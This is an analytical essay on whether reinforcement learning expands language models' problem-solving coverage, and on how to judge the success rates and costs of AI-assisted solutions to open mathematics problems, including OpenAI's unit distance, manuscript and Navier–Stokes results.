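Researchers disagree about whether this training only makes existing successes more frequent or also lets models solve new problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than the base models they came from with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model's coverage after 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models.

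Training can raise average success while lowering coverage if it helps with some problems at the expense of others. Suppose a model's chances of solving two problems are 10 percent and 1 percent, and training changes them to 60 percent and 0.1 percent. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 5.5 to 30 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, its expected coverage falls from 96 to 61 percent, because the model is now much less likely to solve the second problem.

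Whether an ability counts as "already present" in a model depends on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, given astronomically many attempts, even picking tokens at random would produce correct reasoning, as UNIFORM eventually would. They therefore rely on successes within realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. If training raises a model's chance of success from one in a billion to one in ten, the model has gained something new for any practical purpose, even though its chance was never zero.

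Some later evidence for their view is weak. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a model's single-attempt score but lowered its coverage after 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) also argue that training only brings out what a model already knows, but in their experiment with a small model, coverage after 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. The high starting figure supports their argument, but the share of unsolved problems fell by more than 40 percent.

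*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model's coverage after 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success on single attempts kept improving. The paper concludes that training first brings out dormant abilities and then makes them more dependable, but can't supply a technique missing from the model's original training data.

The model's earlier training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning increased both single-attempt success and coverage after 32 attempts when it was applied to a model that had not yet been trained on worked solutions. The paper suggests that models that have already seen solutions to the same questions have less left to discover.

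Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that falling coverage can hide new successes. They trained a model on the same problems 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth rounds, its single-attempt success rate on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while its coverage after 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

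They blame the practice of training on problems the model can already solve. If the chance per attempt is 1/8, at least one of 256 attempts is practically certain to succeed, so more training on that problem can't improve coverage. They apply this reasoning to any problem with one success in eight attempts, but it fails when that success was lucky. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, coverage after 256 attempts is only 23 percent, and training on that one success could raise it a great deal.

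Chen and colleagues also trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its coverage rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Such problems can teach the model something because the rewards are +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, so training can make failed answers less likely even without a success for comparison. Eight failures also don't mean that a problem is impossible, since a model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt fails all eight 92 percent of the time. A model can learn from failures, but a failed answer gives it much less information than a correct one would.

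Outside help can supply a success that the search hasn't found. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without such help, training mainly redistributes the probabilities a model already has. Cai and colleagues gave each model up to 256 attempts per problem to find the limits of its ability. They then chose 20 problems near those limits, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and returned to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point.

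A model can also be trained separately on each problem during a search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, which leaves the language model unchanged and keeps its progress in the programs, with TTT-Discover, which adjusts the model to suit the problem.

A searcher then has to divide the budget between training and further attempts. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studies this choice in a simple mathematical model. More training data makes the share of unsolved problems fall faster over repeated attempts, up to a limit set by the difficulty of the problems. Levi's rule is to spend on training until the trained model is near that limit, and then on attempts. Simulations and two small tests on real data agreed with the predictions, but the mathematical model is far simpler than a language model and assumes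 a perfect verifier.

### Testing the best candidates first

When each test is expensive, a searcher can use past results to decide what to test next. Agrawal and colleagues model a searcher choosing among a huge number of possible designs, such as molecules for a new drug. A predictive model estimates each design's chance of success. The searcher follows Weitzman's rule, testing the most promising designs first and stopping when one succeeds or the next test isn't worth its cost.

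Good predictions can make an unprofitable search profitable without improving any of the compounds being tested. Suppose a success is worth $1 million, a test costs $10,000, and there are 1,000 compounds with an average chance of success of 0.5 percent. If the searcher can't tell them apart, each test returns $5,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so the search isn't worth starting. Suppose instead that the searcher can use a model to identify 100 compounds with a 4 percent chance each, leaving the other 900 with about 0.1 percent. Testing only those 100 and stopping at the first success gives a 98 percent chance of success, takes about 25 tests on average and leaves an average gain of $737,000 after testing costs.

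Better predictions may lead to more tests, by revealing more designs worth testing, or to fewer, by ruling out so many that the searcher gives up sooner. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that faster predictions are of little use if a laboratory can't keep up with the testing. They find that faster tests help most when a laboratory runs them one after another, because it can stop as soon as one succeeds. This is one reason for interest in automated laboratories, where a computer chooses an experiment, robots carry it out and the result improves the next prediction.

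A searcher may also have reason to test an unlikely design if the result would improve later predictions. Suppose 1,000 compounds belong to ten chemical families of 100 each, and only five compounds work, all in the same family, but the searcher doesn't know which one. Finding the first success by testing in random order takes 167 tests on average. If the searcher then tests only the untested compounds in that family, finding the next success takes 17 more tests on average. But if the first success was a false positive, the searcher will probably spend those tests on the wrong family.

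## Open mathematics problems as a test

Open mathematics problems are a good test of repeated attempts because a proof checker can often rule out a false positive within a day, while a false positive in a chemistry laboratory can waste months of work. AI systems solved many open problems in 2026. Luck in finding a proof doesn't affect whether it is correct, so we can't tell from the proofs alone whether the same systems would find them again. We also need to know how many attempts failed and what happened when somebody tried again.

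### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points placed one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A finer grid gives more pairs. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point away from the edges has 12 others at distance one, because 25 is both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains that with a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

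Erdős chose the spacing to suit the number of points and got about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is far higher, at roughly n^(4/3).

An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny at ordinary sizes, since n^0.014 doubles only when n grows by a factor of about 3 × 10^21. But the gain in the exponent stays the same as n grows, whereas the gain in Erdős's arrangement shrinks.

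OpenAI was testing the model, a general-purpose system, on a collection of Erdős's problems, and it produced the mathematics of the proof in a single run. It replaced the whole numbers behind Erdős's grid with a series of larger and larger number systems, built a grid from each in a space of many dimensions, and projected the points onto a plane.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, explains in Alon and colleagues why people had missed this. A good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

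1. They spent a lot of time on the conjecture.
2. They seriously tried to disprove it, although Erdős kept saying it was true.
3. They thought other number systems promising enough to explore at length.
4. They knew enough class field theory, a branch of number theory, to see that existing results could finish the proof.

If each condition held for one mathematician in ten, independently of the others, one in 10,000 would meet all four. The real share could be lower, because few people who work on the geometry of points also specialise in class field theory.

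The third condition was especially hard to meet because the first steps along this route produced no visible progress. Sawin points out that the natural first step is to build a grid from one larger number system and keep that system fixed. Whichever system one chooses, this gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so there is no reason to expect that a series of larger systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another contributor, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but he found the idea intimidating and knew that such attempts often fail.

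Most people had probably been trying to prove the conjecture, so eighty years of failure were weak evidence about the chance of finding a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the model's proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. She adds that, without the model's proof, nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group. If she is right, an attempt by the right people had quite a high chance of success, but they had not made one.

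### Running the model again

Timothy Gowers, who proposed measuring difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need, was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he was careful not to say this had happened.

OpenAI tested something close to this. After checking the proof, it ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of computation and published a chart of their success rates. At the largest token budget, the internal model solved the problem about half the time, according to Understanding AI. Five independent attempts at that rate would have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one proof. By the earlier definition, a success is lucky if it was unlikely within the searcher's budget, so a success at the largest budget was not lucky,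 though a first success on a much smaller budget might have been.

A run can still involve a lot of trial and error. Arul Shankar, who read the model's record of its reasoning, says in Alon and colleagues that the model put most of its effort into possible counterexamples. It moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it found the crucial one. Each idea may have been unlikely to work, even though a run succeeds half the time.

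Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimates that the successful run cost no more than $100. OpenAI released a 120-page summary of the model's reasoning, and Rybin assumed that the full version was 20 times longer, which would make it at most two million tokens. He used a rate of $50 per million tokens, the highest running cost he knew of. At the price OpenAI charged customers for GPT-5.5 Pro, the run would have cost $540. If half of all runs fail and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, a proof costs twice these amounts on average.

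Rybin also compared longer reasoning with separate attempts as ways to use extra tokens, based on a curve from OpenAI that relates success to the length of a model's reasoning. Longer reasoning improved the results more than separate attempts would have. If a short run has a 10 percent chance of success, two separate runs have a 19 percent chance of at least one success, so a single run of twice the length is the better use of the tokens if its chance is above 19 percent. One possible reason is that a long run can build on its earlier work, while a new attempt has to start over.

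Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. But only someone who knows the answer can be sure which hint to give, so we can't infer from this result how often GPT-5.5 would have found the proof unaided.

OpenAI reran this problem because its model had already solved it, so a success rate of one half greatly overstates the model's typical chance on an open problem. Suppose a list contains 1,000 problems. Ten have a 50 percent chance of being solved per attempt, and the other 990 have a chance of 1 in 1,000. One attempt at each will solve about six. The average success rate on reruns of those six will be about 42 percent, although the average for the whole list is only 0.6 percent. The reruns do fairly measure the chance on the solved problems, if the original successes are excluded.

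Rybin estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro solved about 0.4 percent of minor open problems in one attempt. He asked whether the model could solve only 0.4 percent of the problems, or could solve any of them 0.4 percent of the time. He thinks the first is closer to the truth but wants more experiments. Rerunning the model on problems it has already solved can also answer this question. If Rybin is right, it should usually solve them again, but if it has a 0.4 percent chance on any problem, it would need 250 more attempts on average to repeat a solution.

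### One attempt at each of many problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In the prompt, OpenAI told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open. An average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

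Dividing the 372 families by the 4,000 problems gives 9.3 percent, which is not a success rate because a family need not match one problem on the list. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, its consequences, companion arguments and alternative proofs. Some families make progress on a problem without solving it. A few, including one on the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the fixed procedure that produced most of the others.

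OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model may have solved other problems that are not included in the 372 families.

Errors could lower the count. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on its construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a version in Lean, so more than half could still contain such mistakes.

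A correct result may still interest nobody. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suggested that the model itself had posed some of the problems, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when asked about this. A model that writes its own problems might favour ones it can solve, and its success rate on those would be weak evidence of how well it does on problems that people have tried and failed to solve.

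Google DeepMind's earlier search through 700 of Erdős's problems, with its agent Aletheia, shows how much the definition of success matters:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| The AI verifier accepts the answer | 212 | 30% |
| Experts find the answer mathematically valid | 63 | 9% |
| It also answers the question Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| It also seems to be new | 4 | 0.6% |

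The same search therefore succeeded 30 percent of the time or less than 1 percent of the time, depending on how success is defined. The rate for valid answers is close to OpenAI's 9.3 percent, but the two are not comparable because OpenAI's newer model worked on a different list and OpenAI had already selected its results for significance.

The three-hour figure has a similar problem, because it is an average over results and leaves out the time spent on failures. If the model had spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would have been 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family. The true figure could be higher if the model worked longer on problems it couldn't solve.

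Most of the problems received a single prompt, so we can't tell from the release which successes were lucky. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model solved exactly 372 of the 4,000 problems. It might have had a 9.3 percent chance of solving each problem, or it might have been certain to solve those 372 and unable to solve the rest. If it tried every problem again, it would solve about 372 in either case. Only about 35 of those would be problems it had solved before in the first case, but all of them would be in the second.

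If every problem had a 9.3 percent chance of being solved, 95 percent of sweeps would solve between about 336 and 408. The number solved was therefore probably not a fluke, even if many of the individual discoveries were. Anyone who wanted a proof of one particular conjecture would care a great deal whether the individual discoveries were flukes, and a second attempt at each unsolved problem would do much to settle that.

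### Thousands of agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search of about 88 hours that found such a flow, driven by a smooth outside force.

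The search began on 1 September, after a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI assigned groups of AI agents to all the open Millennium problems and to several easier questions. It asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to prove that the flows can break down. Splitting the groups this way avoided what had held back the unit distance problem, where nearly everyone was trying to prove the same side.

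Nearly 100 agents then solved one of the easier questions, a similar problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. It moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. It also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. Partway through, it switched to a better-trained version of the model. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once.

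If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, or about a century for a single agent. Because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, the search was closer to one very large attempt than to 10,000 independent ones. We can't estimate from one success how often an attempt like it would work.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026) calculated that the roughly 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million worth, went to Navier–Stokes. The rest went to the other problems, so the published figures here include much of the cost of unsuccessful searches. The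 $1 million prize, which OpenAI said it did not intend to claim, would not have covered the cost at these prices.

A rival search is some evidence that others could have found the result. The rumour had been about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. On 20 November they announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes itself. By then they could have read OpenAI's proof, so their solution doesn't count as an independent attempt.

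The independence of OpenAI's search is also disputed. Infobae reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas, and that OpenAI denied this. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

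### A mathematician working with a model

In a second announcement, on 20 November, Alpöge said he had worked with Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Understanding AI, a group of independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof checkers had accepted every step.

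A search like this is difficult to divide into attempts, because a mathematician who steers a model can drop a bad approach after ten minutes, suggest a lemma, or combine parts of two failed proofs. The chance of success then depends on both the mathematician and the model, so running more copies of Claude would not reproduce it without more mathematicians of Alpöge's ability. In the October release, by contrast, OpenAI could have doubled the number of attempts just by paying for more computation.

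Forecasters had not expected the proof so soon. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. One surprise is weak evidence that these estimates were unreasonable, since events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten. But the forecasters had few relevant attempts to learn from, because more than 160 years of human failures were little help in predicting what a mathematician could do with a new model.

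Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have proved the hypothesis, without using AI. Masullo had shared a 900-page draft with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it in late November. If the draft is right, two very different searches reached the same result at nearly the same time, and someone would probably have proved the hypothesis soon even if Alpöge's search had failed.

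### Counting the failures

Success rates and costs mean little unless failures are reported too. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 each. Willison pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. If the model had failed on nine problems for each one it solved, at the same cost per problem, the ten results would have cost about $20,000.

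Wood makes the same complaint about the unit distance proof, which doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. The October release was an improvement because it gave the number of problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae. Others could then check whether the model did worse on famous problems than on obscure ones, and retry the unsolved problems with newer systems.

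A test with a fixed list of problems avoids much of this trouble. In June 2026, a group of mathematicians gave AI systems the second batch of First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven basically right. The number of problems is public, but ten is so few that the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths.

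Sutherland objects more strongly to OpenAI's account of the October results. He says everyone should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until the company releases the model and other people can replicate them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company left out its prompts and the computing times for individual problems, although its own advisory group had recommended publishing prompts and computing costs.

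The objection affects every claim about the chance of success per attempt, but not the proofs that Lean has checked, which are correct however many attempts they took. If an agent had needed 1,000 attempts at each problem, most of them unreported, the published proofs would look the same, but a search that seemed to take three hours would have taken four months of computation.

OpenAI has released the manuscripts, many Lean proofs and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families, but the model was still not public in late November. In October it announced that a model had proved part of a harder problem, the Yang–Mills problem, which is also a Millennium problem, but it has withheld the 1,147-page proof and left it with a committee of five physicists, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.

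Outsiders can come closer to repeating the August results. Those results came from an internal version of Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Anyone willing to pay for the tokens can now give the public version the same ten problems and count the failures, though it may differ from the internal one. They would have to keep the model from looking up the published solutions, which a model trained after August might already have learned.

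Problems that a system solves before the answer is public don't have this drawback. thezvi quotes a user, Sauers, who said that agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models had solved some of the October problems before the release. This suggests that at least part of the October list didn't require the unreleased model, but Sauers doesn't say in the post how many problems the agents had tried.
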